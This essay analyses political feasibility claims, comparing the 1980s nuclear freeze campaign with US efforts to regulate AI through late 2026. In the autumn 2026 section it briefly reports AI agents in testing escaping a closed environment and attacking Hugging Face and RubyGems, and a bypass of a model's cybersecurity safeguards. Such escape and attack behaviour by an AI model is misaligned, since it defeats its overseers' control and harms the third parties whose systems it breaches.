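This sequence of events shows that people who pride themselves on realism can be too optimistic. It is a single case with several causes, so it can't show that insider bargaining always fails or that bold demands work. In the two-bill model, the weak bill was sure to pass and was worth 40 points. If it had only the 42% chance that Meng and Rode estimated for Waxman–Markey, it would be worth 16.8 points on average, and the strong bill would be the better choice if its own chance of passing were above about 17%. Advocates of a modest AI law therefore need evidence that it can pass, just as advocates of a pause do.

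Support from AI companies would not be enough. Anthropic circulated its own version of the Senate's AI draft in 2026, and other companies may also offer to negotiate. Advocates could ask any company that negotiates to get its trade associations to support the result. USCAP's environmental groups failed to secure that kind of support.

Polls showing that voters in both parties want AI to slow down could also be falsely reassuring. On the environment, Republicans in Congress moved away from Democrats long before Republican voters moved as far. Members' votes and public commitments on AI would reveal such a split earlier than polls would.

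Democrats passed the 2022 climate credits through reconciliation, but that process is mostly unavailable for strong AI rules. Senate rules limit it to measures that mainly affect taxes and spending, so a licensing law would normally need 60 votes. Congress could subsidise safety research or testing by a simple majority, but a subsidy would not let an official stop a dangerous model. A licensing law that passed would, however, be harder to repeal than the climate credits were, because repeal would normally need 60 votes too.

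## The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s

The nuclear freeze campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop building nuclear weapons at the same time. One country can ban smoking in pubs or cap its own emissions, but the freeze needed a rival's agreement, as a lasting halt to advanced AI probably would. Most Americans liked the idea of a freeze, but many specialists thought it was unworkable, and the two governments never agreed to it. From 1987 they signed treaties that reduced their arsenals, though historians still disagree about how much the campaign contributed.

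### Forsberg's proposal

In 1979 several American peace groups wanted the United States to unilaterally stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, a researcher and doctoral student in military policy, told them that if they asked both superpowers to stop, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree", according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. The goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people", she explained in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*. For activists who preferred a unilateral halt, the freeze was close to an incremental demand.

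Forsberg published her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* in April 1980. She proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to deliver them. They could maintain the weapons they had but not improve them, and would then negotiate reductions.

She planned to spend several years winning over peace groups, large organisations and the wider public before entering electoral politics. Local supporters in western Massachusetts put the idea on the ballot that November anyway, and it won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted. *A Force to be Reckoned With*, Maar's paper based on White House files, reports that these included 30 of the 33 communities there that voted for Ronald Reagan.

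### Why specialists objected

Reagan's administration said the Soviet Union was ahead, so a freeze would lock the United States into second place. Supporters replied that the two arsenals were roughly equal, since the Soviets had more missiles but the Americans had more warheads. In 1964, the United States had proposed a partial freeze and the Soviet Union had refused because it would have been left behind, according to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*. China might refuse an AI pause for the same reason while American companies lead in AI.

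Reagan also thought a freeze would waste bargaining power. In March 1983 he told evangelical leaders that a freeze "would remove any incentive for the Soviets to negotiate seriously" about reductions.

The objection to the freeze that most resembles those in the AI debate was that compliance would be hard to verify. Satellites could spot large missiles, but not a workshop assembling warheads. Even some experts who had thought earlier arms treaties verifiable doubted that anyone could check a ban on production, or that either government would accept the intrusive inspections needed to attempt it. Forsberg argued that a complete ban would be easier to check than a partial one, because any production at all would be a violation. Her supporters added that each side already had 20,000 to 30,000 warheads, so a few secret ones would make little difference. That last argument doesn't apply to AI,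 because a single secret model could matter a great deal if it were far more capable than its rivals.

Many of these experts supported the SALT talks, which had produced a treaty that the Senate had not ratified. They expected that a freeze would take years to negotiate and would distract from that treaty. Some therefore opposed the freeze, while others proposed partial freezes that they thought would be easier to negotiate. A third group shared these doubts but endorsed the full freeze to press Reagan to resume arms talks.

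Unlike the AI safety experts who discouraged Elmore from campaigning for a pause, this last group backed a demand they expected to fail because they thought the pressure would be useful. In terms of the two-bill model, they put a high value on a defeat.

### From the streets to the Senate

On 12 June 1982 the campaign held a rally in New York, the largest in American history at the time. Cortright (2022) puts the crowd at a million in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, a review of a book by Maar, but a photo caption on the same page gives 750,000.

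Wisconsin voters approved a freeze referendum in September. In November, voters in eight of the nine states with a freeze referendum did the same, while Arizona voters rejected theirs. Counting local ballots, about a third of the American electorate could vote on a freeze that autumn. The freeze won narrowly in California, Reagan's home state, by 52% to 48%.

National polls were more favourable. Five surveys in 1983 found average support of 72%, with 20% opposed, almost the same as the year before. But this support depended on the freeze being fair. In a New York Times/CBS poll, 72% supported a freeze at present levels, but only 30% would support one that gave the Soviets an advantage, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage*. Americans polled in 2026 seemed more willing to risk falling behind China for the sake of AI safety. The questions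 were different, though, and it is easier to accept a risk of falling behind than a certain disadvantage.

Congress took up the idea sooner than Forsberg had planned. In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a resolution for the two countries to "decide when and how" to achieve a freeze, a weaker demand than an immediate halt. That August the House rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202.

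On 4 May 1983 the House passed a new, non-binding version of the freeze resolution by 278 to 149, after 42 hours of debate, according to Mackay's *The nuclear freeze resolution*. By then opponents had added so many amendments that both sides claimed victory. One amendment would end the freeze if reductions did not follow within a set time. Maar notes that a week later Congress authorised money for the MX, a new missile that carried ten warheads. On 31 October the Senate voted 58 to 40 to set aside Kennedy's freeze amendment.

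The campaign then asked Congress for a stronger measure, which would end funding for tests of warheads and new missiles as long as the Soviets stopped testing too. Members could no longer support the freeze and also vote for the MX, and the number of supporters in Congress fell. Some of the 278 had evidently meant their earlier votes only as a symbolic gesture.

In 1984 the Democrats put a freeze in their platform, and their candidate, Walter Mondale, lost heavily to Reagan. Maar treats this as a defeat from which the campaign never recovered. Cortright thinks that overstates the damage, because Reagan had adopted much of the movement's language by then and ran as a peace candidate. Voters who wanted arms control could therefore have chosen either man.

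### What stood in the way

Optimism among arms control experts could not have overcome Reagan's opposition to the freeze, because only the president could negotiate it with Moscow. Reagan would almost certainly have vetoed even the symbolic resolution, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*. The resolution's 278 votes in the House were seven short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and the Senate opposed the freeze anyway.

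Maar blames politicians who used the campaign's popularity and then weakened its demand. But the binding version had fewer supporters in Congress than the vague one, so weakening the demand probably did not keep the campaign from winning a freeze. The campaign may have lost some public attention as a result, along with the clarity that had made the idea popular.

It is less certain that the Soviet Union would have blocked a freeze. In October 1983 its government formally proposed a freeze with "effective verification" at the United Nations, and the General Assembly adopted the proposal by 84 votes to 19. The United States voted against it, and American officials dismissed the offer as propaganda. They may have been right, but they did not test the offer by negotiating.

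Critics had doubted that Moscow would ever accept intrusive inspections, but it did under the later START treaties. This shows that a rival's refusal can be less permanent than experts assume, though a freeze may still not have been negotiable in 1983, when the country had a different leader.

### The dispute over Reagan's change of course

Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms agreement his predecessors negotiated, and he filled his administration with people who distrusted such agreements. Yet in April 1982, a month after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution, he began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Talks on long-range weapons opened that June.

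The files that Maar studied confirm that the White House took the campaign seriously. That April, the national security adviser, William Clark, wrote that the freeze "may be the most important national security opportunity and challenge" the administration faced. An aide to the chief of staff argued for adopting the word "freeze" to win over part of the movement. Memos written at the time are better evidence than memoirs, but these mostly concern how to beat the campaign, which the administration could have tried to do through publicity alone.

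Clark's successor, Robert McFarlane, linked the freeze campaign to policy. *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* quotes him telling Wittner that to get money from Congress for new missiles, "you had to have an arms control policy worthy of the name". McFarlane was speaking years later, but he had helped run the effort against the freeze and had little reason to exaggerate the campaign's influence.

According to Knopf's *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018), Reagan had meant to finish building up American forces before negotiating, but the campaign made him start sooner. Knopf concludes that protesters had little influence over the details once serious talks began. Although he joined the protests as a student, he credits them with less than Wittner does. Wittner argues that public pressure also drove Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, to the disarmament agreements that followed.

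Bush disagreed. "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd," he said in 1992, crediting "peace through strength". On this view, the American build-up forced the Soviets to make concessions. Wittner answers that Mikhail Gorbachev and his advisers denied being intimidated by American power, although they would have been reluctant to admit it. Other historians credit Reagan's hatred of nuclear weapons. Knopf thinks this hatred was real but latent, and that the campaign may have helped bring it out.

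The campaign peaked in 1982 and 1983, but the arms talks achieved little until after Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, which makes it hard to give the campaign most of the credit for what they later achieved. Wittner replies that Western peace activists had influenced Gorbachev too. Notes from a Soviet leadership meeting in February 1987 record him explaining a major concession on missiles in Europe as a response to world public opinion. The notes are good evidence that protest mattered, but they don't show what the American demand for a freeze added, because much of the protest was European and directed at particular missiles.

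*Efficacy of AI Activism*, a forum discussion of what AI campaigners can learn from earlier movements, puts protest's influence at roughly 20–40% for Reagan's shift in the 1980s and 5–15% for the treaties that followed. These shares are judgments and can't be measured precisely, but giving protest more credit for the shift than for the treaties fits Knopf's findings.

### A proposal that was supposed to fail

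In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", an offer that several of its supporters thought could never succeed. The United States would cancel the medium-range missiles it planned to put in Europe if the Soviet Union removed the ones it already had there. Thomas Graham, an American arms control official, told Wittner that the administration chose this offer to make sure the negotiations failed. Other officials denied that, but agreed that they had European protests in mind. Britain's prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, later wrote that she had gone along with it hoping the Soviets would never accept.

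In 1987 Gorbachev dropped the conditions that had blocked a deal. Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, thought it would be "political dynamite" for the United States to back out of its own offer, and the two countries signed a treaty that December. The American freeze campaign can't be credited with the offer, which came four months before the Kennedy–Hatfield resolution. But the episode shows that experienced officials can be confidently wrong about feasibility, and that a government may find it hard to withdraw a public offer once its rival accepts it.

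### How institutions absorbed the campaign

No government adopted the freeze, but the range of policies that American politicians could support seems to have moved. Reagan endorsed a rival resolution under which both sides would reduce their forces to equal levels and then freeze them. Several moderate senators who disliked both the freeze and Reagan's negotiating position proposed a "build-down", in which each country would retire two old warheads for every new one. The administration added a version of this proposal to its negotiating position. Most studies of radical demands lack this kind of evidence from a legislature, although the senators may have been reacting to the stalled talks as much as to the campaign.

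The sociologist David Meyer writes in *How to Save the World* that people in such movements stop protesting once political institutions seem able to manage the problem, even if they have not solved it. He doubts that the movements fade because people get tired. Governments can use arms talks to calm opposition at home as well as to limit weapons. After the 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, for example, the superpowers moved their tests underground and carried out more of them.

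Reagan's talks similarly made protest seem less urgent while both countries went on building weapons. Meyer still counts such responses as partial victories, because even the most influential movements usually get much less than they ask for. He also thinks the return to arms control gave Gorbachev room to continue his reforms. If he is right, the talks that weakened the campaign also helped bring about cuts that went further than a freeze would have.

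### How far the comparison with AI goes

MIRI's *The Coalition* cites strategic arms reduction, from the same period, as a precedent for an AI halt led by the United States and China. The freeze proposal is closer in form, because it asked two rivals to stop where they were and let each other verify that they had.

The biggest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is who pays for the technology. Governments were the only customers for nuclear weapons, so Congress could restrain the arms race by refusing to fund it. It cut the planned number of MX missiles from 200 to 50, and after several years of lobbying it cut off money for nuclear tests, according to Cortright. AI companies have private investors and paying customers, so Congress could not stop them by withholding federal money.

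As Koonin pointed out, those customers would also lose something if AI stopped improving. *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen* argues that bombs also differ from AI because countries had little reason to keep making them more powerful beyond a certain point. A freeze would have left both superpowers able to destroy each other, so neither would have had to give up its main protection. A country that paused AI would keep its existing models, but they might protect it poorly against a rival that had secretly built better ones.

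Meyer's account of absorption probably applies to AI more directly. Talks between the United States and China could reassure voters without limiting what anyone builds. Campaigners could make this less likely by saying in advance which limits and inspections they would count as progress.

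## How judgments of infeasibility about AI rules compare with events since 2023

Sceptics who said in 2023 that the United States would not pause AI have been right so far. By early December 2026, no federal law halted AI development or required companies to get a licence before releasing a model. But some events that seemed far-fetched in 2023 had happened. A government order had led Anthropic to take its newest models offline, the heads of rival AI companies had called for slower progress, and members of Congress had written bills that would let officials block a model's release.

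### State laws and the attempt to stop them

In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have barred companies from releasing a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly severe harm. Both houses of the legislature passed it, so it was wrong to assume that lawmakers would never vote for such a rule. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models.

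A year later Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53, the disclosure law that defenders of modest demands can cite as a success. But the defeat of SB 1047 may have helped SB 53 pass. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts to advise on AI rules, and Wiener drew on their report to write SB 53. Ziosi and colleagues expect California's choices in carrying out SB 53 to affect AI rules in other states and abroad.

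In New York, as in California, the legislature passed a stronger bill than the governor would sign. The RAISE Act, which passed in June 2025, would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after lawmakers had agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53.

Opponents of regulation also asked for more than they could get. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of President Trump's budget bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion, voted for removal after a compromise collapsed, so the margin overstates how many senators had disliked the ban all along. It also suggests that support can vanish quickly once people expect a measure to fail.

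### The June order against Anthropic

The Trump administration mostly left AI companies alone until June 2026. That month, an executive order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*).

On 12 June the Commerce Department went much further, telling Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Fortune (2026) reported that the requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) confirms that the company withdrew both models to comply.

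According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said the government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use in cybersecurity. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that Anthropic considered the problem narrow and the order disproportionate. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology rules.

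Elmore called this a "partial pause", which overstates it, because Anthropic's other models stayed available and the order did not stop anyone from training new ones. But Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) described the step as unprecedented, and the administration took it without asking Congress for a new law. Elmore recalls that the Berkeley experts and much of the tech world used to treat AI progress as unstoppable. The order showed that an American government could at least take a leading model off the market overnight.

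### The autumn of 2026

By September, OpenAI had revealed that AI models it was testing had escaped a closed environment, reached the internet and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced he was leaving the industry. He said the people building AI believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic supported him and put the chance of human extinction above 10%.

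On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, lists his three proposals:

1. AI companies should let outside evaluators work inside them.
2. Companies in democracies should agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
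3. Democratic governments should seek a global arrangement with authoritarian ones, as far as possible.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with him. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, asked for a national law that would require testing and let the government block unsafe models. In January, Amodei had written that transparency laws were the right place to start, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Within eight months, Anthropic had gone from publicly requesting light regulation to requesting strong regulation.

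Trump and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, refused the next day. Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that would not happen. Johnson said Congress should resist imposing "some sort of emergency moratorium" and that companies could stop whenever they liked. He said he would call members back to vote "if we had a solution", but the companies did not agree on one, according to Phifer's *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (2026). On 14 September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

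Expectations of a Senate AI safety bill rose and fell within three weeks. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. The draft, by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar, would have let the government block unsafe models and, as Stan noted, overridden state AI laws. By 16 September, the window for acting before the midterm elections was "essentially shut", according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. On 29 September, the same reporters wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that the talks had stalled.

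On 23 September, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar unveiled a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. It would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

On 29 September the Democratic senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a different bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The bill would have set up a safety board with enforceable standards and given the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Warner said he had pared it down as far as possible. Cruz objected, saying the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority and that federal standards should also deal with the "patchwork" of state laws.

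The same day, Trump and AI executives signed a commitment that made each company responsible for developing its technology safely. It included the words "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). That morning, Johnson had told an interviewer that he hoped any guardrails would be voluntary, according to Stan's *'I hope it's voluntary'* (2026).

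In the November midterms, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January. According to Krueger, voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 data-centre ballot measures. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after campaigning for a moratorium on building data centres. Sanders said that AI had become a major campaign issue nationwide. Smith and colleagues thought it had rarely been the headline issue (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). Both could be right, since an issue can come up in many races without deciding most of them.

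After the election, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called for an AI pause and for a joint congressional committee modelled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946. Two House Democrats and a Republican launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Newsweek reported that one of its founders, George Whitesides, called the choice between doing nothing and banning AI a false one. The caucus is therefore a sign that more members want AI safety laws, but not that they want a pause.

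### Talk, bills and law

The strongest proposals so far are bills and drafts. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared three from the House and Senate in early December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- **FRONTIER Act.** Representative Lori Trahan's bill is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
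- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, which makes it a licensing law.
- **SAFE AI Act.** This draft would put government evaluators inside companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte had proposed overriding state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, although he and Trahan are still talking. The bill may have lost his support as it became stronger, just as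 McCain's tobacco bill lost the tobacco companies' support.

The administration's own scheme is harder to classify. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX as participants. On 3 December the force's chairs and the companies set deadlines for four goals, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month.

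Hashim and colleagues write that Schiff's licensing bill would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. But Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that calls the agreement nonbinding. Companies may feel unable to refuse a government that took two models offline in June, though Congress has not required them to seek approval.

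### Comparing judgments with outcomes

The table lists dated statements by identifiable people or groups about whether a government would adopt AI rules, along with major demands for rules or for a ban on them. A demand counts as having held if its supporters got what they asked for. The entries are prominent cases, not a random sample, so the number of successes doesn't measure anyone's general accuracy. Elmore also recorded the experts' views three years after hearing them.

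| Judgment or demand | Date | What had happened by early December 2026 | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter: pause training for six months | March 2023 | Companies kept training and no government imposed a pause | No |
| Berkeley experts: a pause is all but impossible | 2023 | Members of Congress had proposed a pause, but not enacted one | Yes, so far |
| Berkeley experts: extinction is too weird for a mass movement | 2023 | Senators and company heads discussed it openly, but the ballot measures concerned data centres | Partly |
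| Christiano: governments are unlikely to pause AI without much clearer evidence of danger | October 2023 | Incidents made the danger clearer and pause bills followed, but none passed | Yes, so far |
| Supporters of SB 1047: ban unreasonably risky models in California | 2024 | Newsom vetoed the bill | No |
| House Republicans: bar state AI laws for ten years | May 2025 | The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 | No |
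| Supporters of the RAISE Act: ban unreasonably risky models in New York | June 2025 | Hochul signed a weaker law | No |
| Gold: senators may introduce a bipartisan bill within a week | 10 September 2026 | The talks stalled | No |
| Everett and Gold: Congress has almost no chance to act before the midterms | 16 September 2026 | Congress passed no AI safety law before them | Yes |
| Associated Press: the Sanders–Casar bill faces "long odds" | September 2026 | Congress had not passed it | Yes, so far |
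| Representative Thomas Massie: Congress will never bite the hand that feeds it | December 2026 | The new Congress had not yet met | Too early to tell |

Pessimists were good at predicting what would become law, but less good at predicting what respectable people would be willing to discuss. Someone who predicted in 2023 that every strong AI bill would fail would have an excellent record. But as the two-bill model showed, that record is almost no help in explaining why the bills failed.

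The failures of SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act are more informative because legislators tried to pass them. Their supporters' confidence did not remove the obstacle that both bills met. Later events have also supported Christiano's judgment, which specified what might make a pause more likely, since politicians became more interested when evidence of danger grew.

### Why the debate moved

The safety incidents came before most of the autumn's proposals. Amodei based his warning on the Hugging Face attack, and Senator Andy Kim mentioned recent incidents when he spoke in support of Warner's bill. But incidents have little effect until people hear about them, and some were reported late. OpenAI's agents had attacked a software service called RubyGems two months before the Hugging Face attack, but The Wall Street Journal reported this only after Coxon's resignation had put AI danger in the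 news.

More capable models better explain why the administration acted in June, three months before the resignation. Its order against Anthropic concerned Fable 5's cybersecurity capabilities. The effect of greater capability is hard to separate from the effect of the incidents, because a weaker model might not have been able to break into another company's systems.

Company leaders' statements may have prompted the September debate, since within a day reporters were asking Trump and Johnson to respond. However, in June Anthropic had called for slowing or suspending development, and in late July Altman had said that developers might need to slow down. Neither statement drew a comparable reaction. The leaders seem to have had more influence after an incident and a resignation gave people a reason to listen.

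Earlier advocates and legislators had left material that others could use quickly. Thune and Klobuchar were building on a bill they had got through a committee in the previous Congress, and Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal already had a bill for a federal testing programme. It is harder to show that campaigning for a pause changed any legislator's mind, because members who proposed a pause in 2026 may have been responding to the same events as everyone else.

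Anger about power bills best explains the votes on data centres. In May, Kyle Saunders, who writes a newsletter on AI politics, argued that no organised backlash against AI existed yet. In September, Saunders (2026) wrote in *AIPolitics 29* that the backlash had arrived in statehouses and county commissions, and that it was more about utility bills than the technology.

The House under Johnson was ready to act on that complaint. A committee voted 52 to 0 for a bill about who pays for the power lines and substations that data centres need. The bill would require many state regulators to consider charging large data centres the full cost, but they could decide against it. Krueger thinks voters want a pause on AI itself. Polls give him some support, but a vote against a local data centre is weak evidence that voters want a pause. Fear of losing jobs to AI could increase support for either a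 pause or measures aimed at data centres.

The incidents and the growing power of the models probably did the most to start the shift, because they also influenced officials who had no sympathy for AI safety advocates. Company leaders then helped make the shift national news. Nobody has enough evidence to say exactly how much each cause contributed.

### Whether the companies meant it

Some critics thought the calls for a slowdown were about money. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei was making a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic might want to slow down because they were spending so much. They also saw signs that the leading companies were forming a cartel, since Amodei wanted the companies to be free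 to coordinate and the companies were reportedly setting up a body to regulate themselves. Wimbish and Dayen thought the government could use existing laws instead of panicking.

The evidence on AI companies' motives is mixed. Altman said he would not take OpenAI public in 2026 "given everything happening with safety", which could be a real sacrifice or an excuse for a company short of money. Anthropic asked for a power to block models three months after the government had, in effect, used such a power against it. But under the narrow version Anthropic circulated in Congress, its own models would rarely be at risk of being blocked.

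Company leaders can make a policy seem respectable whatever their motives, but their motives matter more for which laws they later support. A company that supports regulation to hold back its competitors will probably oppose a law that costs it more than it costs them.

### Two explanations that fit the same events

The sequence seems to fit a self-fulfilling account. Many insiders had privately feared AI, if Coxon is right, but each saw few others saying so. Coxon spoke out, Hubinger backed him up, and within days the heads of three companies had called for a slower pace. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies also signed a petition asking the government to help pace development. By December, legislators were proposing rules that few had thought worth drafting. On this reading, people's silence had hidden years of existing support for strong rules.

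The other explanation is that people changed their minds in response to events. Amodei wrote that he had become convinced of the need for more prudence "over the last few months". If so, he had not been hiding a wish for a slowdown since 2023. Hubinger does not fit the idea that people hid their views well either, since he said publicly in 2023 that he would press a button to stop progress for decades. The incidents could have persuaded many people at about the same time, which would look like a chain of people encouraging one another.

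Both explanations predict little open support before the autumn and a lot afterwards. Private messages from 2024 and 2025 could help distinguish between them by showing whether insiders already wanted binding rules or thought them premature.

The two state bills provide some evidence for each side. Legislators in California and New York passed bans on unreasonably risky models before the incidents of 2026, so strong rules had more support than many pessimists thought. Yet both governors insisted on weaker rules, and more optimism among advocates might not have changed that.

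### What the refusals show

In autumn 2026, Congress neither passed strong AI rules nor voted on them, although company leaders had spoken up, polls favoured slowing down, and several bills were ready. Johnson and Trump still said no, and Cruz blocked even a bill that its sponsor had cut to the minimum. This is the best evidence from 2026 that structural obstacles, and not only silence and pessimism, held back strong federal rules. It is not conclusive, because the campaign had lasted only weeks and a new Congress takes several months to write most laws.

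The refusals also rested partly on beliefs. Johnson said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China and that the companies could not agree on guardrails. A credible Chinese offer or a joint proposal from the companies would have weakened those reasons, though he might have found others. Trump opposed legislation, but his administration had asked for early access to new models, taken two of them off the market and pressed companies to hire auditors. He seems to object less to government power over AI than to Congress deciding how he must use it.

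One obstacle will disappear in January, when Johnson's party loses control of the House. Democrats will then decide which bills reach the floor in both chambers, but they will still need some Republican senators to end a filibuster and two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. If Congress passes a strong bill and Trump vetoes it, observers will have much better evidence than they do now of what the obstacle is.

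Massie, the outgoing Kentucky Republican, made a new judgment of infeasibility when he said Congress will never "bite the hand that feeds it." He was replying to Amodei, who had predicted an intense few months for AI legislation. Massie argued that technology executives write the rules for their own industry and fund the politicians who pass them. He wanted a president and cabinet secretaries who would break this pattern, and he did not ask for weaker rules because of it, so he was pessimistic about Congress, not about regulation in general.

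His remark could still help make itself true if campaigners who believe it stop lobbying Congress, or if members decide a serious AI bill is a waste of time. Congress would show he was wrong only by passing a law that the largest AI companies had fought, since a law they had helped write would be consistent with his view. If Congress passes nothing by the end of 2028, that alone won't show he was right about the reason. One would also need to know whether members brought a strong bill to a vote, who voted against it, and whether those members had taken the industry's money or had opposed such rules before the industry offered it.
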